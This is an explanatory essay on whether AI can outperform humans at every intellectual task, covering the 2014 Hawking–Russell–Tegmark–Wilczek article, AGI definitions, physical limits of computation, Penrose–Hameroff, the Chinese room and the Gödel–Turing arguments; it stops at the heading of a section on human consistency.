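# Will AI outperform humans at every intellectual task? The dispute over fundamental limits

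## What did Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek claim, and what would make it true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, translating, planning and diagnosing. Researchers have disagreed about how far such machines can go since the field began. Some hold that nothing stops AI from outperforming people at every intellectual task, meaning any task whose result is information (a proof, a plan, a forecast, a text) rather than a bodily action. Others think there is a limit. Some of them cite theorems of logic, some the nature of the brain, and many the weaknesses of whatever method is current.

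In the spring of 2014, four scientists told newspaper readers that there is no fundamental limit to what AI can achieve. Stephen Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek taught physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the only AI researcher among them. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, which they feared would tempt people to dismiss the idea of such machines as science fiction. HuffPost ran the piece in April, on the film's opening weekend, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The Independent published nearly the same text on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

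### Three claims in one article

In the article's best-known sentence, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek claimed that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". The one reason they gave was that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than the particles in a human brain.

Read literally, the sentence is false, because there are several fundamental limits, meaning bounds set by physical law or a theorem that no design can pass. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, lists some that would bind any machine: signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information uses energy, and there are questions that no program can answer. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek, as physicists, surely knew this. The reason the four gave supports a narrower and more interesting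 claim, that no fundamental limit sits at the level of the human brain.

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek also wrote that "an explosive transition is possible", drawing on the British statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. People would soon be far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention they needed to make.

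Finally, they wrote that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had a stake in this, since all three sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes the article names (University of Cambridge, 2014). That does not make the complaint wrong, but it concerns research priorities in 2014, and whether it is right does not depend on what machines turn out to be capable of.

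### Possible is not the same as likely or soon

The two technical claims in the article are about what could happen, and neither includes a date. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic is possible in the same sense, since nothing in physics rules it out, although nobody is digging one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote that a study of what is physically feasible can show at best what will happen if people want it, and that "it will still not tell us when it will happen". Good is a cautionary example, since he expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

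The step from "possible" to "will happen" needs further premises, which the philosopher David Chalmers sets out in his version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In his account, people first build AI as intelligent as an average human. They or their machines then extend it beyond the most intelligent human. From there it grows until it is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

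Even with no defeaters, the last step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false. For example, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker might build a successor only 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, the next gain might be 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The gains would never stop, but together they would come to about 21 per cent, a modest improvement rather than an explosion. Genewein and colleagues consider the question open because there is no precedent on which to base a forecast.

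The claim about particles survives either way. Machines could overtake people slowly, through decades of ordinary engineering, without any explosion at all.

### Outperform whom?

A claim that machines will outperform people must also specify which people. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in "practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community do not meet this definition. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a live conversation.

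Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard. It requires an AI system to be at least as capable as people across the range of intellectual tasks. "As capable as people" is vague, so in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) divided it into levels.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems at this level |
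|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

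A narrow system does one clearly defined job, while a general one has to reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues could name a narrow system for every level, but they put the best general systems, including ChatGPT, at level 1. From level 2 upwards, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The comparison group matters because an average chess player would rank very high in a sample of the whole population.

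People disagree about whether GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI mainly because they use different standards. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that it and its rivals already were AGI, because they could handle so many subjects and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if the system is often wrong. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, took a well-educated adult as the standard and scored ten mental abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 got 27 points out of 100 and its successor GPT-5 got 57. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

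Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek probably had a high standard in mind in 2014. They imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, which pool the judgement of a great many people, and out-inventing human researchers. Genewein and colleagues state such a standard explicitly. Their superintelligence beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, because otherwise people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

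A single exception would refute the claim that AI will outperform humans at every task. It would not refute Bostrom's claim, which was about "practically every field", or that of Morris and colleagues, which was about "most" tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who helped write *From AGI to ASI*, define a machine's intelligence as its average reward over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no real computer could run, has the highest possible average on this measure, but a specialist may still beat it on any particular task.

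Speed and cost belong in the comparison too. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is far more useful than one that needs six hours, even if both get it right. Lower cost also makes a system more useful, but costs change fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a billion-dollar job would cost about $250,000 in six years. High costs can therefore limit what machines do this year, but they are unlikely to be a fundamental limit.

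Under all of these definitions, a machine outperforms people if it gets better results, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't think as people do.

### How today's systems learn

The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models. A language model is a statistical model, which means its numerical settings come from data. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To generate text, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats.

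Training gives the settings their values. A computer runs the model over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and after each guess applies a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The computer then adjusts all the settings slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Any grammar or facts about France in the model are there because they helped it predict text, not because someone wrote them in.

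In 2011, three years before the article, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig argued about what the success of statistical models explains. Chomsky attacked the statistical approach, and Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defended it.

Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. For example, a model might write twenty solutions to a mathematics problem while a program checks the final answers. The computer then adjusts the model's settings so that solutions like the correct ones come up more often. This matters for any argument about ceilings on AI ability because rewarding correct answers can favour a method that no person ever wrote down, whereas text prediction pulls a model towards what people have written.

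Researchers measure the outcome with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the questions and answers were in the training text, a high score may show only that the model memorized them, so Burnell and colleagues want test items to stay private. They also want the human comparison group to work under the same conditions as the machine, including the same instructions and tools. Many published comparisons between AI and "human level" don't meet that standard.

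### Four kinds of limit

People who say AI faces a limit may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

Physics sets some absolute limits. Better equipment can reduce the delay on a video call from London to Sydney only so far, because light takes almost 60 milliseconds to cover the distance. Such a limit would count against what Hawking and his co-authors claimed only if it kept machines at or below the level of the brain.

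A limit of logic comes from a theorem, such as Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) builds on his proof to show that, under strict definitions, a system that never errs and that people assume never errs must fail on some problem those people can solve. Comparing AI with humans also requires settling whether people escape such theorems or face the same kind of limit on other problems.

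There are also limits of method, which apply to one way of building AI but not to others. A printed telephone directory, for example, starts to go out of date as soon as it is printed, however good the printing, but an online directory can be updated. Today's models have a similar weakness because they are poor at continuing to learn after training ends, which Genewein and colleagues list among the practical limitations of current AI. A limit of method can delay progress by years or decades, but it cannot refute a claim about what arrangements of particles can do, because that claim is not specifically about language models.

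The task can also set the limit. Two players who know noughts and crosses well will always draw, and even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. A task ceiling is the best result that anyone, human or machine, could reach. Where people have already reached it, a machine can only equal them, so on a strict reading "AI will outperform humans at every intellectual task" is trivially false. The claim worth debating is that machines could match people at every task and beat them wherever the best human result can be improved on.

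## Does physics allow machines that think better than people?

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek needed one sentence in 2014 to say why machines could overtake the brain: no law of physics stops particles from computing better than it does. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

- Minds are physical. When people think, the matter in their heads does the thinking, with no help from outside physics.
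- Computers can match what brains do, either because thinking is a form of computation or because computation can get the same results some other way.
- The brain is not the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking.

If all three are true, a machine that outperforms people is physically possible. Scientific critics usually dispute that a computer could match a mind, and rarely deny that minds are physical.

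### What the physicists argued

Hawking returned to the subject in October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In the transcript that accompanies the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he sees "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concludes that computers can, in theory, emulate human intelligence "and exceed it". But if brains and computers can achieve the same things, it follows only that computers can match human intelligence. To conclude that they can exceed it, Hawking also needed the premise that some arrangement of matter thinks better than a brain.

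*Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (Wilczek, 2015) starts from what the biologist Francis Crick called the "Astonishing Hypothesis", that the mind emerges from matter. Wilczek thought the hypothesis looked inescapable, because neuroscientists had found no limit to their progress and computers could do more and more of what we call intelligent. If it is true, he wrote, all intelligence is machine intelligence, and natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. He admitted that "only" understated the difference. A brain uses a vast number of slow, noisy units at once, while most computers take fast, exact steps one after another.

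Four years later, Wilczek (2019) gave a fuller defence in *Ecology of Intelligence*. He pointed out that physicists have tested the laws of matter at temperatures and densities far more extreme than those in a head. Since physicists know how matter behaves under the mild conditions in a head, he argued, an engineer could in theory copy all the workings of a brain. He called this a thought experiment and said it was not at all practical.

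This argument rests on a good track record. It won't convince someone who believes in an immaterial soul, but that person has to explain how the soul moves particles in the brain without any experiment detecting the effect.

Tegmark's version starts from what intelligence is, which he described to The Guardian, in an interview quoted by MIT News, as "simply a kind of information processing" by elementary particles moving around. On this view the material doesn't matter as long as the processing is the same, just as a game of chess is the same game with wooden pieces or by post. Software already has this property, which Genewein and colleagues call substrate independence. They list it among the advantages of digital intelligence because a program can move from one computer to a better one. People disagree about whether it is also true of whatever brains do.

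### Could a computer simulate a brain?

In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, one that can run any program given enough time and memory, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This principle, if true, would settle the matter, because a brain is a finite physical system. A perfect simulation of a mathematician's brain would produce the same proofs as the mathematician.

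However, Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one, but the known general methods are too slow to be practical. Just writing down the state of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible settings, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on quantum effects of that sort, an ordinary computer could still simulate a thought in principle, but it might need longer than the age of the universe to do so.

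The principle is also a conjecture. Genewein and colleagues rely on a closely related claim, that an idealized ordinary computer can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They describe this claim as widely accepted "though not entirely undisputed" and name one dissenter, Roger Penrose.

### Penrose, Hameroff and the quantum brain

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, had concluded from Gödel's theorem that human understanding includes something no computation can reproduce. He then looked for a place in the brain where this non-computational process could happen. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, each protein in these tubes enters a superposition, a combination of two shapes at once. An effect of gravity eventually makes the combination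 collapse into one shape, and they argue that these collapses produce the part of understanding that computation cannot.

A particle's superposition is lost, for all practical purposes, if anything nearby interacts with the particle in a way that depends on which state it is in. Physicists call this decoherence. Engineers often keep quantum devices extremely cold to avoid it, but a brain is warm and wet.

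Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a superposition could survive in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions rush in through its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions both inside and outside the cell, some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, easily enough to tell inside from outside. A collision with any one of the million ions is enough to destroy the superposition, so it lasts only a millionth as long as it would for one ion. Tegmark calculated that it would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink travelling along the tube in two places at once, and got 10⁻¹³ seconds.

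Replying in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, but said their theory had never used them. They said Tegmark had tested the wrong model of microtubules. Their theory has no travelling kink, and its two versions of a protein are only about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, some ten million times closer together than Tegmark assumed. They also objected that in his formula superpositions last longer as the brain gets warmer, the opposite of what physicists observe. With their corrections, they calculated that superpositions could last up to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They thought this might rise to a tenth of a second if gel and ordered water shield the microtubules.

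| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron loses its superposition (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule loses its superposition (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| The same, corrected (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| A neuron fires | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Thought, speech and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

Hameroff's side therefore needs the shielding to make the quantum states last long enough. Rosa and Faber, who belong to neither side, concluded in *Quantum Models of Mind* that the Penrose–Hameroff theory is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark's calculations for particular cases don't rule out every kind of quantum brain.

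Tegmark also had a more general argument. Even if some undiscovered part of the brain could hold a superposition for a long time, it would have to communicate with neurons to affect what a person thinks or does, and as soon as it did, it would decohere too. This argument isn't quite conclusive, because a quantum computer also loses its superposition when it delivers an answer, and the answer can still be useful. But nobody needs quantum computation to explain how neurons fire, and Tegmark noted that there was no experimental evidence for the kind of change to quantum theory that Penrose wants.

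Even if Penrose and Hameroff are right, and brains do something that ordinary computers cannot, engineers might learn to build a device that exploits the same physics. Evolution would already have built one from protein, the microtubule. Wilczek expected that if quantum processing turned out to matter, engineers could add it to a machine as a module. The four scientists' 2014 claim was about arrangements of particles, so it would still hold even if the digital computer were the wrong arrangement.

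### The Chinese room

In 1980, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against thinking computers. He imagined a program that answers written questions in Chinese so well that Chinese speakers mistake it for a Chinese speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a closed room with the program printed out as instructions in English. People push Chinese characters under the door. He looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and pushes other characters back out. The people outside think they are corresponding with someone who understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

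Philosophers have criticized Searle's Chinese room argument for over forty years. One common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man in it does not. This disagreement doesn't affect whether machines can outperform people, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right, a machine could outperform every human at every intellectual task without understanding any of them.

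Searle also liked to say that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The model produces no water, but the result of an intellectual task is information, which a computer model can produce. A model of an accountant, for example, can get the accounts right. Searle held that brains are themselves machines, within physics, and that their particular biology gives them understanding.

### Too complex to model?

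Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think machines will always perform worse than people. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), an article from Smith's university, quotes their view that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. They kept the core argument in the second edition of their book, published in 2025.

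The weather is a familiar example of a complex system. Air, water and heat constantly affect one another, and a tiny error in today's measurements grows until a forecast of the exact weather two months from now is worthless. Brains are presumably harder to predict, as they have about a hundred billion neurons whose connections change with experience. It is plausible that no one will ever predict what a particular person will be thinking in two months' time.

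AI doesn't depend on predictions like that. A weather model can simulate a realistic May even though it can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on 3 May next year. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original without thinking any worse.

A machine can outperform a brain without modeling one. Stockfish plays better chess than any person, and its programmers didn't need to know how a grandmaster's brain works. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, makes the general point that the most efficient ways of performing a task need not resemble the brain's.

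A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that chess is a closed game with fixed rules, while conversation, science and business are open-ended. But the case against AGI then depends on a further claim, that only something very like a brain can cope with open-ended tasks, and the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't establish that claim. Language models are a problem for this defence, because their developers got them to hold conversations by fitting them to text, without a mathematical model of the people who wrote it.

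### Is the brain the best that matter can do?

Nobody has a theory of the best possible thinking machine, so nobody can prove that a better one than the brain is possible. But the evidence strongly suggests that it is, because the known constraints on brains come largely from being part of an animal.

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), by the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, argues that people have reached the physical limit of their own intelligence because of how much energy they can get from food. Cooking let our ancestors get more energy from what they ate, and so support bigger brains. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and Dettmers says her gut could not supply enough energy if they were any larger. Even if he is right about the biology, this limit comes from pregnancy and digestion, so it would not apply to machines.

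Wilczek compared transistors, which can switch about ten billion times a second, with human vision, which stops registering a film as still images at about 40 frames a second. The ratio is 250 million, which he rounded up to a billion. Human senses also fall well short of what physics allows. Our eyes reduce a narrow band of the spectrum to three crude averages and can't detect polarization. A machine that needs to see ultraviolet can be given a camera for it.

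Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can also be duplicated exactly, including everything it has learned, and that the copies can pool what they learn afterwards. A surgeon's skill, by contrast, is lost when the surgeon dies, and a replacement needs years of training. Copying and speed fairly easily supply the step missing from Hawking's argument. Once a machine equals a good researcher, running it ten times faster gets ten years of thinking done in one, and running a thousand copies provides the workforce of a research institute.

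Speed and numbers don't help with everything. If an experiment on mice takes two years, a faster thinker still waits two years for the result. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess player will mostly suggest the same mediocre moves. Being slow may even have advantages. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep concepts partly because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine that can take in a whole library may have less need for such concepts. Genewein's group replies that models trained on human writing seem to learn human concepts, at least to some degree, though they don't know whether this is enough.

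A particular fast machine might disappoint for these reasons, but none of them is evidence that evolution, working with cells and limited energy from food, happened to produce the best possible design.

### The limits physics does set

Physics does limit every thinking machine, and one limit concerns energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases a minimum amount of heat. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Under the laws of physics, two different states never become one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. Unless the computer has only moved it to another part of the memory, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

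The minimum energy is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ gives about 7 × 10²¹, the number of bits a 20-watt machine at that temperature could erase each second.

To see how generous that is, you need an estimate of what the brain does. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be enough to match it. He counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. He preferred to estimate how many FLOPs it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He found estimates of between 10¹³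 and 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ was necessary.

One FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, and on ordinary hardware many of those steps erase bits. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by 10¹⁵ therefore doesn't show that physics allows a 20-watt machine seven million times as powerful as a brain. If a FLOP erases 10,000 bits, for example, the energy limit allows 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, which is 700 times Carlsmith's central figure and only seven times the top of his range.

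Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit to set an upper bound on how much the brain could compute. The brain runs on only 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to replace each erasure, a computer performing that many FLOPs a second could match the brain. He found the conclusion persuasive but didn't think the method guaranteed it.

None of this limits a machine to the level of a person. A machine can use more power than the brain's 20 watts, and a 20-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, not to computing as such. Lloyd recounts that John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, wrongly guessed that every logical operation must use up this much energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation with reversible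 steps, which lose no information and therefore have no minimum energy use.

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, worked out a limit that reversible computers can't avoid. Any change from one state to a clearly different one takes time, and the less energy is available, the longer it takes. A system with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that put all the energy in its mass (9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc²) into computing could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

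No one is going to build that laptop, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach such limits. But even if each FLOP takes a million logical operations, the laptop's limit is more than a billion billion billion times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Critics of the 2014 article could say that physics does set a fundamental limit, but that limit is far above the brain's computing power.

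In 2020, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second cost about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost a billion dollars, performed 4 × 10¹⁷. By Carlsmith's estimates, hardware with enough computing power to match the human brain already existed. He added that to match human intelligence, such a computer would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it and the right software, which might be very hard to create.

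### Dettmers, Fu and the chips we actually have

A machine can be physically possible and still be beyond any living engineer. In 2019, Wilczek was sure that an engineered entity could do anything a human can, but he thought it would take decades, if not centuries, because "the engineering substrate just isn't there". Chips are flat, delicate and made in expensive clean rooms, while brains use all three dimensions and repair themselves. He thought engineers could see how to catch up in these respects. He was more impressed that brains grow from cells that copy themselves, and that a neuron has thousands of connections, compared with perhaps a hundred for an electronic component.

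Software gets around some of this. Each unit in an artificial neural network can have thousands of connections even if the components of the chip running it do not, because the chip works through the connections in turn. This requires a great deal of fetching from memory, since the chip has to retrieve the numbers for each connection.

Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods of running AI models on less hardware, thinks people who predict AGI treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that data has to travel. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for calculation, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says you could easily make a chip that does ten billion billion calculations a second, but you couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make it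 useful.

His other main premise is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. If each equal improvement in an AI model multiplies the computing needed by ten, three improvements multiply it by a thousand. For years this was affordable because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, kept getting much better for the money. Dettmers says this stopped around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on tricks that work only once, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected improvements in how data centres connect their chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. In his opinion, a superintelligence couldn't solve this problem because it would need exponentially growing resources too.

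Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, published a reply a week later. He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He accepts that the constraints are real but says that developers waste most of the hardware they have, according to the summary of his case in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity for calculation, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. The models of late 2025 were also built with older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest and largest clusters. The two men then debated in person in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck.

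Fu's point about waste is a good one, but raising 20 per cent to 100 per cent makes training at most five times as fast. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. However, a sixty-year average could hide a recent slowdown, and some recent gains may come from the one-off tricks Dettmers describes. One such trick is to store numbers in fewer bits, and a 4-bit number can be halved in size only twice more.

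Better software is probably a bigger problem for Dettmers's argument. Genewein's group estimates that many small improvements in method cut the computing needed to train a model to a given standard by about a factor of three each year. Dettmers expects diminishing returns from new ideas too, and thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. He gives reasons for this but doesn't prove it.

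Dettmers also requires "true AGI" to do physical work, and much of his essay is about robots, factories and whether a machine that folds laundry would be worth the money. Those arguments don't settle whether machines can outperform people at intellectual tasks, where he takes AI's abilities seriously. A month later he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, should produce more than 90 per cent of all code and text.

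If Dettmers is right about GPUs, he has found a limit of the current method of building AI, and possibly a very expensive one. No law of physics can keep machines below human level, because the human brain is a physical device that already works at that level on 20 watts.

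## Do theorems set a limit that people escape?

Even if physics allows machines that think better than people, logic might rule them out. In the 1930s the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel and the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that systems of a certain kind cannot answer some questions. Ever since, people have used their theorems to argue that no machine can equal the human mind. The theorems are not in dispute, but the argument also requires that people can answer the questions that machines cannot.

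### A program that does the opposite

Turing's theorem is the easier of the two. Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. A checker that could always tell whether a program will stop would settle that conjecture and many others.

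Turing showed that no such checker can exist. Suppose a programmer had one. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever". The programmer could use it to write a new program, Contrary, which works like this:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
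3. If the checker reports "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker reports "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker reports that it stops, and stops if the checker reports that it runs forever, so the checker is wrong either way.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of the table behind it. List every possible program down the side and the texts of the same programs along the top, and fill in what happens:

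| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| Program 2 | runs forever | **runs forever** | stops |
| Program 3 | stops | stops | **stops** |
| Contrary | runs forever | stops | runs forever |

Contrary reverses every entry on the diagonal, shown in bold. It differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on, which means it can't be on the list. But the list contains every program, so Contrary can't exist. The checker can't exist either, because the rest of Contrary is trivial to write.

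### A true sentence without a proof

Gödel had found a similar limit in 1931, for proofs instead of programs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a machine can check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

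Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. A claim that one string of symbols proves another then becomes a claim about two numbers, which can be stated in arithmetic. He used this to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system did have a proof of G, it could check that proof by arithmetic and so also prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G. A consistent system can't prove both, so it has no proof of G. That is what G means, so G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't remove the limit, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind.

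Peano arithmetic is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that it can prove that G is true if and only if the system is consistent. This leads to Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. The equivalence also means that nobody can know G is true without knowing the system is consistent.

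### Turing's answer and Lucas's reply

Turing (1950) discussed what he called the "Mathematical Objection" in the article that introduced the Turing test. He accepted that every question-answering computer will get some yes-or-no questions wrong or never answer them. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

He didn't want to dismiss the objection lightly, because catching a machine out gives people a feeling of superiority. But he thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it. Besides, each victory is over only one machine, and there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Another machine might easily answer the question that defeated the first.

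The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is a complete model of the mind. Every machine follows definite rules, he said, so what it can assert about arithmetic corresponds to what some formal system can prove. That system has a sentence, G, that the machine can't produce as true, but a person, he argued, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that it is true. In a retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but said that Gödel's gave him something more.

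Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent moves first. The opponent specifies a machine, and Lucas finds its sentence G. The opponent may add G to the machine, or even a routine that keeps adding such sentences, but the improved machine is still a definite machine with a G of its own. Another machine could prove the first one's G, but that doesn't help the opponent, who has to name a single machine that does everything a mind can do.

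According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But Lucas himself left more room for AI than that suggests. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects and called the Gödel question they cannot answer "niggling". He also allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might one day answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act", but that label would probably not matter to the builders.

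### Can people tell that their own reasoning is consistent?

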